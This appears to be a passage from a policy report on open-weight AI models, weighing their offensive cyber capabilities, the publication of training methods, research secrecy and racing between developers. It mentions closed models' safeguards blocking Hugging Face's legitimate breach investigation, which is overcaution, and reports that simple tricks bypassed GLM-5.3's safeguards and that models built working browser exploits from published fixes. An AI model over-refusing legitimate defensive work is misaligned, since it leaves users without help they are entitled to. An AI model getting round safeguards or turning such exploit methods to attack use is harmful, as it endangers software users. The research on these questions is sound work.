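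K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, and the leading US models reached step 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it a way in.

The Decoder suggests that K3 may be weak at exploits because Moonshot trained it on Claude's outputs, which contain little advanced hacking. Whatever the cause, the gap closed quickly.

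| Model | Access and date | ExploitBench score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open, June 2026 | 21% to 24% | CAISI alone, then with AISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open, July 2026 | 32% | AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open, August 2026 | 54% | Z.AI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed, April 2026 | 41% | CAISI |
| Mythos Preview | Closed, April 2026 | 57% | CAISI |
| Mythos 5 | Closed, June 2026 | 78% | Z.AI |

The figures for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 come from Z.AI's launch, as reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Testers set up the benchmark differently, so small differences in the table mean little. But if Z.AI's figure is roughly right, an open model took about four months to come close to Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues also judged that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind, and Anthropic had no commercial reason to overstate a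 competitor's abilities.

The institutes tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure the models' full capabilities. A criminal using the public versions would get much less out of them. Fasano and colleagues found that simple tricks bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on the protected Claude models. An open model can therefore be more useful to an attacker without special access, even if it scores lower on every benchmark.

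### The lag since September

Later tests mostly agree with AISI's estimate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI and found that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Open models are also getting better at long attacks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the AI security firm Irregular, found K3 much more reliable than earlier open models, though K3 solved nothing in the firm's hardest set. GLM-5.3 completed three of the thirteen multi-stage attacks Irregular gave it at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

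In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the lag between closed and open models was roughly unchanged. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, launched in October, did about as well as June's Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security. One of them had antivirus software running on every machine, and a successful attack cost about $42, according to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

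According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced this model's ability to write exploits before releasing the weights. The model still matched Mythos 5 at attacking networks, perhaps because an attacker can get far into a network with stolen passwords and badly configured machines.

Even if open models stay the same number of months behind closed models, the difference in ability can grow, because closed models sometimes improve suddenly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two newer models broke into it in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. If open models take another five months to match that, defenders will have the same time as before to prepare for a much larger change.

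All these estimates measure from the date a closed model was released, but its developer had it for some time before that, so they can't show whether open models are falling further behind unreleased ones. If closed developers wait longer to release their models, that gap will grow even if open developers keep the same pace. The extra time helps the public only if the company shares the unreleased model with defenders, or uses it to find flaws and reports them.

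### When wider access helps defenders

Preparation matters most if attackers would gain more from a release than defenders would. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, set out five questions for judging whether publishing AI research prevents more misuse than it causes. The questions also apply to releasing weights. Two are whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can put it to use. The other three are how much publication adds to the search for a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to spread.

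| Question | A flaw in a program | The ability to make a dangerous virus |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Often, because they search for flaws too | Less often, because few people have the skill |
| Can they use it? | Often within days, from anywhere | Only with materials, equipment and time |
| Does publication bring in more defenders? | Yes, anyone who works on the program can help | Some, but they need laboratories and specialist training |
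| Is there a good solution? | Usually a corrected program | Sometimes a vaccine or a drug |
| How hard is it to spread? | Copying it costs almost nothing, though many people install it late | Manufacturers have to make it and health workers have to deliver it |

Computer security researchers often publish the flaws they find, usually after giving the maker time to prepare a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe accepted that this often helps defenders, but warned against assuming the same about publishing AI research. Some AI abilities exploit weaknesses in people or institutions that can't be patched the way software can, such as bank customers' readiness to believe a familiar voice on the phone.

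Publishing a single software flaw shows the maker exactly what to repair, but publishing a capable model lets people find flaws in any program they choose, including old ones that nobody maintains. The record of software disclosure therefore supports open weights only for programs whose owners will repair the flaws that they find with the model or learn about from others.

### The letter and Amodei's reply

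In their open letter, NVIDIA and other companies base their claim about defenders on the example of software. They argue that defenders with models as good as the attackers' can detect, simulate and respond to attacks, and that many teams can find and repair flaws instead of leaving the work to a few providers.

The argument for release is strongest when attackers already have an equally good model, as a well-funded state might. Releasing another one then gives them little, and it helps defenders who have nothing comparable. The case is much weaker when the release would give attackers the ability for the first time. Defenders also don't need open weights, because a closed developer can give them access without giving it to everyone. But that kind of access is hard to scale. Anthropic could vet the large organisations in Glasswing, but small hospitals, town councils and volunteer programmers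 would probably wait much longer for a place.

In the reply that Anthropic published, Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. In biology, for example, he says a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas defence would take years even in the best case. He points to Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines.

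The example shows that the letter's argument about cybersecurity isn't enough to support its conclusion about open weights in general. If preparing for a new virus takes years and open models catch up in months, the lag is too short for defenders who start when a closed model first shows the ability. Defenders would have to build defences beforehand that work against many viruses, such as checks on DNA orders.

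Amodei may be too pessimistic about how quickly attackers could act. Making a virus still takes laboratory work, and trials of AI help for novices have not shown that a model removes this obstacle. But models do help with planning. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus with frontier models than with only the internet.

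He wants pre-release tests to settle whether open models help attackers more than defenders. Such tests can measure how much a model helps someone trying to make a virus, but not how fast a country can manufacture vaccines or how many hospitals install software patches. The balance between attackers and defenders also depends on those things, so governments would have to study them separately.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

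When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August, it published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Reports differ on how serious the vulnerabilities were. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* describes more than 1,000 as critical or high severity, while SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) calls 1,097 of them medium to high. Some were about 40 years old, so many rounds of human review had missed them.

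The ledger shows that these models can help defenders a great deal. But Z.AI compiled the ledger before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, so it is weak evidence that defenders need those weights. A company can keep its weights private and still use the model to search other people's software for flaws. Open release allows searches that the company would never do, such as a bank checking private code that it won't send to a Chinese developer. It also lets attackers search for flaws that haven't been fixed. The ledger averages nine flaws per project, which is a lot to fix for projects that depend on a few volunteers.

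Z.AI reports that GLM-5.3 slightly beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, but completed only 130 tasks in a timed test of building attacks, against 247 for Mythos 5. This is somewhat reassuring, because a model that is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them helps defenders more than attackers. Defenders can repair a flaw without being able to exploit it.

But GLM-5.3 can also build attacks from fixes. Open-source projects often publish a fix before users receive it, and the fix shows where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave the model fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet shipped. It built working attacks on all six versions of the browser that came out between 17 September and 26 October. A victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer.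 Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than two days.

The researchers meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, but they spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. A beginner could not have paid for that, though one capable group could build such a setup and share it. The researchers spent about as much on Chrome without producing a successful attack. The work also helped defenders, because the attacks on the latest versions of Firefox relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed.

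Their experiment suggests that using preparation time to fix flaws can also help attackers. When defenders use AI to repair thousands of flaws, the published fixes contain clues to those flaws, and attackers who can read them can target anyone who installs updates late. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, then shipping them quickly. They make no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

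### The Hugging Face case

Safeguards on a closed model can block requests from a company that is under attack and needs help at once. Axios reports that in July, Hugging Face was investigating a breach involving OpenAI's models when safeguards on US frontier models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. This is a good example of what the letter's signatories have in mind, although Hugging Face was one of them.

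Defenders' requests can look exactly like attackers' requests. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, but none of ten exploit-building tasks with no stated purpose. Attackers can easily avoid such refusals by leaving out their motive, while stricter refusals block the people investigating an attack.

Closed developers could solve much of this problem by vetting security teams and giving them versions with fewer restrictions. They would have to do this before an attack, since a company can't wait weeks for approval while its servers are being attacked. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the investigation even though it was about four months behind the best closed models at hacking, so the case doesn't show that defenders need open weights at the frontier.

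### Evidence from the autumn

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisited his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open model in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had since reached Mythos's level and, more than a month after its weights came out, there was little public sign of extra damage. A wave of critical flaws followed in October, including one in the web language PHP. Lambert largely kept his view but worried that "fine" was the wrong word for a long and expensive period of repairs. He also noted that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack, since the attacker still has to get victims to the malicious page.

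The lack of visible damage counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month or two is too short to show that the release was safe. Intruders may stay hidden for months, and victims don't always report break-ins. The flaws reported in October are ambiguous evidence too, because a rise in reports may mean that defenders are finding flaws before attackers do.

An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on making computer systems more secure. Better security is worthwhile whether or not anyone restricts open models, since attackers can also steal or jailbreak closed ones. But delaying attackers can still be useful, even if they eventually get the models. If defenders are repairing flaws faster than new ones appear, each month before an open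 model's release leaves fewer flaws for attackers to find with it. Otherwise, a longer delay only postpones the damage.

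## Publishing algorithmic insights

Keeping a model's weights closed delays others only until someone else trains an equally good model, and published methods shorten that delay. Algorithmic insights spread dangerous abilities less directly than weights do, because they are useful mainly to other developers. A criminal benefits only if one of those developers later releases a better model.

In other respects an insight is harder to control than weights. Weights go out of date, but a good method can improve every model that anyone trains afterwards. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017. Hardly anyone still runs the models those researchers trained that year, but developers still use the design. Insights are also easier to copy. To steal a closed model, a thief has to get a very large file past a security team, whereas an engineer who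 changes employers can simply remember a method. And although a developer can try to keep virology out of a model, it can't publish a faster training method that works only on harmless subjects.

### Levels of disclosure

Developers can choose how much of a discovery to reveal.

| What the developer reveals | What a competitor gains | What the competitor still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| That something is possible | A reason to spend money on it | Find an approach that works |
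| Which direction worked | Permission to drop the other approaches | Work out the details |
| The method | Instructions a skilled team can follow | Write the software and collect the data |
| The code | Working software | Obtain the data and computing power |

Revealing only that something is possible can change what competitors do. Suppose a company could spend $50 million on a project that would be worth $200 million if it worked. If the company thinks the chance of success is 10%, it expects to lose $30 million and doesn't start. If a competitor's announcement raises its estimate to 80%, it expects to gain $110 million and starts work.

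Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier, traces how GPT-3 and eight similar models were developed. After OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, DeepMind had a better model within seven months. Meta took 23 months to match GPT-3 with OPT-175B, and let researchers apply for the weights. Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers they needed in 2020, but hadn't realised how useful such a model would be or how predictably models improve as they grow.

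In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier (2022) guesses that GPT-3 sped up both companies' work by six months, with a 90% range of one to eighteen months. The range is wide because he based the estimate on a few interviews, trends in computing and his own judgement. DeepMind had already begun building larger language models before GPT-3 came out, although one of its researchers told him that GPT-3 added "an organizational push".

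Excitement about GPT-3 grew most after people with access to OpenAI's API began posting what the model could do, rather than when the paper appeared. A company can therefore reveal that something is possible by selling it, even if it publishes nothing about how it works.

### From o1 to R1

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning on the model's written reasoning, and that results improved with more training and more time spent reasoning, but it did not publish the detailed method. It also hid the raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

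DeepSeek released R1 four months later with a paper describing a fairly simple method. The training program gives the model maths and coding problems whose answers the program can check, and the model writes several solutions to each. The program then adjusts the weights to favour the solutions that score above the group's average. In one of DeepSeek's experiments, this training alone raised a model's score on a US maths competition from about 16% to 71%. DeepSeek also described two more complicated approaches that had failed, so readers knew that trying them might waste time.

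DeepSeek had published the core of its training procedure seven months before o1 appeared, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI's announcement helped it. But R1 roughly matched o1 on several tests, so OpenAI's secrecy about its method protected its lead for only a few months. DeepSeek did not release its training code or data, and within days of R1 coming out, Hugging Face started a public project to reconstruct them.

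### Reconstruction from pieces

People can often piece together a withheld result from what others have published separately. Cottier calls this a "diffusion cascade". OpenAI did not publish the software it had used to train GPT-3 across many chips. Nvidia's researchers filled that gap and published their code, Megatron-LM. Meta, the Israeli company AI21 Labs and two open research groups then used it to build their own large models. A Brown University student who had earlier copied GPT-2 said that with Megatron and enough money, a high school student could do the same.

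Neither Nvidia nor anyone else who contributed a tool, a dataset or a paper about scaling had published GPT-3. Each contribution looked minor by itself, so reviewing disclosures one at a time can be misleading. Suppose a method depends on four design choices with five options each, only one combination works, and testing a combination costs $100,000. A competitor with no information might have to test all 625 combinations, at a cost of $62.5 million. A paper that reveals one of the choices still leaves 125 combinations, which could cost up to $12.5 million to test, so its authors may think it gives little away. But if three more papers each reveal another choice, the competitor needs only one test.

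Real researchers don't search blindly, so they need fewer tests even without hints, and each hint saves them fewer. But the harm from a disclosure still depends on what others have published and will publish, which the people making the disclosure can't fully know.

A developer that wants to withhold a model may therefore also have to guard its training software, datasets and engineering details. Cottier recommends that developers give researchers structured access to large new datasets instead of publishing them, and that leading developers talk privately about the risks of disclosing important insights. Developers can also delay publication. He estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind the paper on its Gopher model for nine, both partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. He thinks the delays probably slowed the spread of similar models significantly,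 but does not estimate by how much.

### The access and performance effects

Most published insights make training cheaper, which has two effects. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models performance as p = f(i), where i is the money spent on computing for training and f improves over time as chips and algorithms get better. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given amount of money buys better performance, so the developers who spend the most can build more capable models. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020) had drawn the same distinction for methods that need less data.

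Suppose a leading developer spends $1 billion on training, a smaller one spends $10 million, and someone discovers a method that makes training ten times cheaper. The table shows what each developer would have needed to spend under the old method to get the same result.

| Developer | Before the discovery | Everyone has the new method | Only the leader has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, spending $1 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
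| Smaller developer, spending $10 million | $10 million | $100 million | $10 million |

If everyone has the method, the leader stays a hundred times ahead in these terms, but anyone with $100 million can train a model that used to cost $1 billion. If the leader keeps the method secret, its advantage grows to a thousand times. Publishing therefore spreads abilities the leader already had, but doesn't let the smaller developer catch up. Secrecy limits those abilities to fewer developers but concentrates power further.

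A second tenfold gain would bring the leader's original result within the smaller developer's budget. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a standard image recognition task every nine months between 2012 and 2022. At that rate, the cost would fall a hundredfold in about five years, or sooner with better chips. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the same task cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

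A single developer's improvements can matter too. If a competitor could copy everything that produced the 2.5-fold gain Moonshot reported for K3, it could spend $40 million to get results that used to cost $100 million.

Pilz and colleagues point out that performance has a ceiling in many applications, so the leader's advantage matters less once smaller developers reach it. For misuse, the ceiling may be the level at which a model can guide someone through making a pathogen. Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders to discover dangerous abilities first and want them to prepare defences before others catch up, though they warn that this may not work in biotechnology. Publishing efficiency gains shortens the time available to prepare. It can also weaken legal limits on training and, as Nick Bostrom has argued, tighten competition between developers.

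### Independent rediscovery

Withholding an insight delays others only until someone else finds it. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling, another developer would have made an equivalent discovery in about six months, with a 90% range of one to eighteen months. The delay shrinks as the number of competitors grows. If five competitors each had a steady chance of finding an insight and would each take 30 months on average alone, the first would find it after six months on average.

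In October 2026, two companies made the same mathematical discovery almost simultaneously. It concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle with n switches and a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. The task is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies every condition. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which two computer scientists proposed in 1999, held that the number of steps grows exponentially with n for every method, to at least about 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c above zero.

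OpenAI announced on 26 October that its AI had refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) by finding a 3-SAT algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. Anthropic published its own refutation the next day. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core of that refutation on 16 October without human input. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that two other researchers, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had posted simpler proofs by 28 October. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) described an even simpler proof.

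Anthropic's model found its algorithm ten days before OpenAI's announcement, so it didn't need the hint that a refutation was possible. If OpenAI hadn't announced its result, the result might have stayed secret for only days. O'Donnell and Kintali could read a complete proof before writing their simpler ones, so their speed shows how quickly people improve a published method, not how quickly they could have found one after hearing only that the hypothesis was false.

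The solution to a famous mathematical problem may also be unusually easy to rediscover. Both companies knew exactly what to look for and could check a proof by computer. An insight about training, however, may come from a question nobody else has thought to ask, and may take expensive experiments to confirm.

Publishing OpenAI's algorithm was easy to justify because nobody could do damage with it. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm amounts to trying every setting unless the puzzle is far too large for any computer to store.

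### The cryptographic weaknesses

Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, chose not to publish the details of discoveries that could do real damage. On 5 December 2026, they announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

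An attacker still learns from this that the weaknesses exist, that they lie in the mathematics rather than in faulty software, and that at least two companies' models can find them. The companies also disclosed that the weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, because those standards rely on different mathematics. That suggests to an attacker that the older systems are a place to look. Withholding the dates makes sense because they could help a competitor work out how capable a model has to be to find the weaknesses.

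But the companies could hardly have warned defenders without revealing that a danger existed. Banks, governments and software makers need a reason to replace their cryptography years earlier than planned. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own move to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. Defenders know what to do once they are told that the new standards are safe, and the details of an attack would add little.

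Complete silence might not have lasted anyway. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, reports that rumours about such discoveries circulated before the companies confirmed them, along with unfounded ones.

The method may have to stay secret for a long time, because replacing cryptography across the internet takes years, whereas a browser maker can often fix a software flaw within days. Two companies have already found weaknesses independently, and they acknowledge that "American labs are not the only research labs", so their secrecy helps only if defenders move quickly.

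Anthropic did publish a separate result on lattice cryptography, which the two companies describe as unrelated to the withheld weaknesses. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) explains that Anthropic's algorithm could in theory solve some of the puzzles behind a new generation of cryptography, but not those behind the current generation. Publishing such a result lets cryptographers examine it before more people depend on the new systems. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that this kind of stress-testing makes cryptography stronger.

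### The case for secrecy

Some safety researchers think that even their own work can be dangerous to publish. The best-known example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studied alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue their developers' intended aims. In November 2018 it began withholding most of its results unless it had a specific reason to release them, usually an expected safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called it the first prominent AI research organisation to no longer publish all its findings openly.

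MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) explains the worry with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic puts upper and lower bounds on an answer, which makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster. If alignment research produces ideas like that, everyone should have them. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it helped researchers discover the machine learning methods that can. An alignment idea could likewise lead to more powerful AI five or ten years later, and MIRI thought its researchers couldn't reliably tell beforehand which kind of idea they had.

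MIRI's other main reason for secrecy by default was that its researchers thought more freely in private. When they expected to publish, they avoided ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, including many they most needed to explore. Under the policy, they could explore an idea first and decide later whether to share it.

Conjecture, a company founded to work on alignment, wrote a more detailed policy. It classes each project as secret, private or public. A secret project has a written list of everyone who knows about it, and any new project that might conceivably make AI more capable should start as secret. Conjecture counts it as a leak even to let outsiders know that it is interested in a published technique for training models faster. Researchers have far more published techniques than they can test, and they can use a serious company's interest to decide which to try.

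The most demanding version of the case against publishing applies to nearly all AI research. Its supporters compare the time needed to make advanced AI safe with the time needed to build it. If making it safe would take ten more years and building it eight, a paper that saves both safety researchers and developers a year still leaves safety two years behind. To help, a paper has to save safety researchers more time than it saves developers, who are more numerous and have more money to apply its findings. On this view, alignment researchers should share most results only with trusted colleagues.

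Some supporters of interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, take a more moderate position. They want the field to grow, which would be hard to do in secret, and they doubt that it is close to making models much more capable. But they expect it would start to do so before it solved the safety problem. At that point, they think researchers should share their results only within a network committed to not using them to build more powerful AI.

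### Objections to secrecy

The strict argument depends on developers noticing an alignment idea and using it, but most ideas in AI get little attention until somebody shows that they work. Researchers publish many more ideas than anyone can test, and most are useless. The idea of training a bigger language model was familiar before GPT-3, for example, but OpenAI showed how well it worked. This objection is persuasive for an untested theory, but it does not justify publishing the results of an expensive experiment, because other developers would learn from them exactly which idea to fund.

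Secrets also get out. Conjecture calculates that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is only 21%. Even at 99% each, it is 74%. For a large developer with a thousand people who are each 99.9% reliable, the chance is 37%. Conjecture responds by telling as few people as possible, but a company can't easily hide a training method from the engineers who have to use it. Those engineers can later leave for a competitor, and they will still know what worked even if they have signed a non-disclosure agreement.

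The effects on research are harder to measure. MIRI expected its policy to make it more difficult to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism, and it accepted that others might waste time rediscovering its results. Losing criticism is particularly serious for safety methods, which can look reliable until an outsider tries to break them. For example, O'Brien and colleagues knew from earlier studies that TAR, the tamper-resistant training method, held up poorly against fine-tuning. If its inventors had kept it secret, they might have kept trusting it. A safety method also does little good if only one company knows it, because other companies' models may be just as dangerous.

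MIRI says it spent several years after 2020 reconsidering its approach before making policy and communications its main focus. This history doesn't settle whether secrecy helped or harmed its research, and outsiders can't easily judge work they never saw.

These objections are strongest against keeping safety research secret by default, and weaker against withholding a result that makes training much cheaper and has little to do with safety. Such a result may still leak or be easy to rediscover, but a delay of several months can be useful if defenders have a use for the time.

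### What leading developers publish now

In 2022, Cottier thought it 70% likely that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less about their language models than they had in the previous three years. OpenAI soon did. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, architecture, training data, training compute or training methods, citing competition and safety. OpenAI had predicted in its charter years earlier that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing.

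Closed developers still publish a great deal, but much of it is about what their models can do. Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 open mathematical problems in one night in October. The results included a faster way to multiply matrices and a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central problem in computer science. For the 3-SAT result, Anthropic published the algorithm, a computer-checked proof and the amount of text the model produced to find it, but identified the model only as an internal Claude research model. The methods used to train such models are far more valuable to a competitor than the proofs.

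The companies also publish safety research that is relevant to training. The paper on GRAM, which Anthropic researchers helped write, describes how to build a safer model but gives other developers little help in building a more powerful one.

Developers of open-weight models disclose more about how they build their models than closed developers do, as DeepSeek did with R1 and Moonshot with K3. Their papers can make a method public even when the company that first discovered it has kept it secret. A leading developer that withholds its methods may therefore gain only the few months its competitors need to find their own, unless those competitors also decide not to publish.

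## How openness affects racing between developers

When developers publish methods and weights, their competitors catch up sooner, and a developer with competitors close behind has less time to make its own model safe. This argument against openness applies even if nobody misuses a model, because the danger is that the least careful developer wins a close race.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, gave the argument its standard form, and a journal published a revised version in 2017. By openness he mainly meant releasing source code and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. He was most concerned with the last stage of a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His argument runs as follows:

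1. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the leader.
2. Some safety measures take time or make an AI less effective.
3. A developer with a narrow lead that adopts such a measure may lose its lead to one that doesn't.
4. The more competitors are close behind, the likelier it is that at least one will go ahead without the measure.

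Therefore openness makes it more likely that the winner skipped safety work.

Bostrom gives two examples of how safety measures could put a developer at a disadvantage. Developers might need six more months to design and test controls after the rest of the AI is finished, because some controls depend on the details of the finished system. Or a safe AI might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a year's lead could take the six months and still finish first, but one with a two-month lead could not.

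Publication does much more to narrow a lead that comes from a better idea than one that comes from more computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.AI combined. A published method that helps every developer equally leaves that gap unchanged. Some methods, including the transformer, help more when a developer has more computing power, and the largest companies also read their competitors' papers.

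Publication also gives small developers a better chance of winning. Bostrom illustrates this with a simple model in which building an AI takes several new ideas. Suppose one researcher has a 10% chance of finding any particular idea in time. If the AI needs three ideas, the researcher has a 0.1% chance of finding them all, and a team of ten has a 28% chance. If others have already published two of the ideas, the researcher's chance rises to 10% and the team's to 65%. Publication therefore reduces the team's advantage from 276 times the researcher's chance to 6.5 times.

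A harder objection is that the closed developers are already racing each other. When Kimi K3 came out, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were less than a point apart on the Terminal-Bench test. Even if nobody had published weights, neither company could have spent six months on safety work without a serious risk that the other would overtake it. Openness adds competitors to a race that would be close without them. Openness would matter more if the leading companies agreed to slow down.

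### Bostrom's other considerations

Bostrom also saw advantages in a closer race, since it makes one small group less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, saying that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

But a closer race also makes it harder to solve problems that need worldwide coordination. If some future technology makes destruction easy and defence difficult, a world with many independent powers may be unable to stop one of them from using it. Bostrom thought the political effects of a closer race would probably, on balance, raise the risk of human extinction and similar disasters. He accepted that someone who cares mainly about people alive today might reasonably disagree, because a closer race could spread the benefits more widely, and getting some share of an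 enormous fortune matters far more to a person than getting a larger share.

He was sceptical that several competing AIs would keep each other under control. The AIs might not act in people's interests, and openness encourages developers to use the same designs, so the AIs could all have the same flaw.

The benefit he took most seriously was outside help with safety. Developers can more easily fool themselves about how safe an AI is than about what it can do, because they get clearer feedback about its abilities. Outsiders may correct this bias and may also care more about the public good. His verdict therefore depended on what a developer is open about.

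| What the developer shares | Bostrom's verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good in the near term, dangerous late in the race | Spreads benefits, but narrows leads |
| Safety techniques | Good, if they don't reveal too much else | Every developer can use them |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but competitors may race harder |
| Goals and governance | Generally good | Competitors have less to fear from a developer whose aims they share |

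The first row depends on timing. Bostrom thought a developer might start open and become closed later, because a method published long before the end of the race would have spread anyway. The case for early openness is weaker now than it was in 2016. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) reported that the heads of the leading companies expect AI as capable as human experts within about two to five years. If they are right, a method published today could still give competitors an advantage near the end of the race.

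### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the trade-off between safety and speed mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so extra safety always slows its progress. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

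Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a competitor's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Teams don't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and think a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.6. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it about a 30% chance of success, worth 0.3. If it lets the leader win, there is a 60% chance of a success it values at 0.5, which is also worth 0.3. The second team therefore gains nothing by overtaking. But if the leader took any more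 care, the second team would do better by overtaking it.

In a numerical illustration of Bostrom's argument, shrinking the lead from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the leader's safety to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 80%.

The next table gives the average chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when μ is 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
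|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, but they can make it less likely when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more for winning than skimping on safety. If μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

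More information also tends to increase the risk, because a team that knows a competitor is close has a reason to cut corners. "Information" here means knowledge of the teams' capabilities, not their methods. A company that publishes its benchmark scores provides this information even if it keeps its training recipe secret. AI developers already publish scores with nearly every release, so the last row of the table is closest to their situation, whether or not they publish weights.

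Publishing a method has a different effect in the model, because it brings the teams' capabilities closer together. If publication halved every capability gap, it would have the same effect as halving μ. For two teams with an enmity of 1 that know each other's capabilities, the risk would rise from 42% to 67%.

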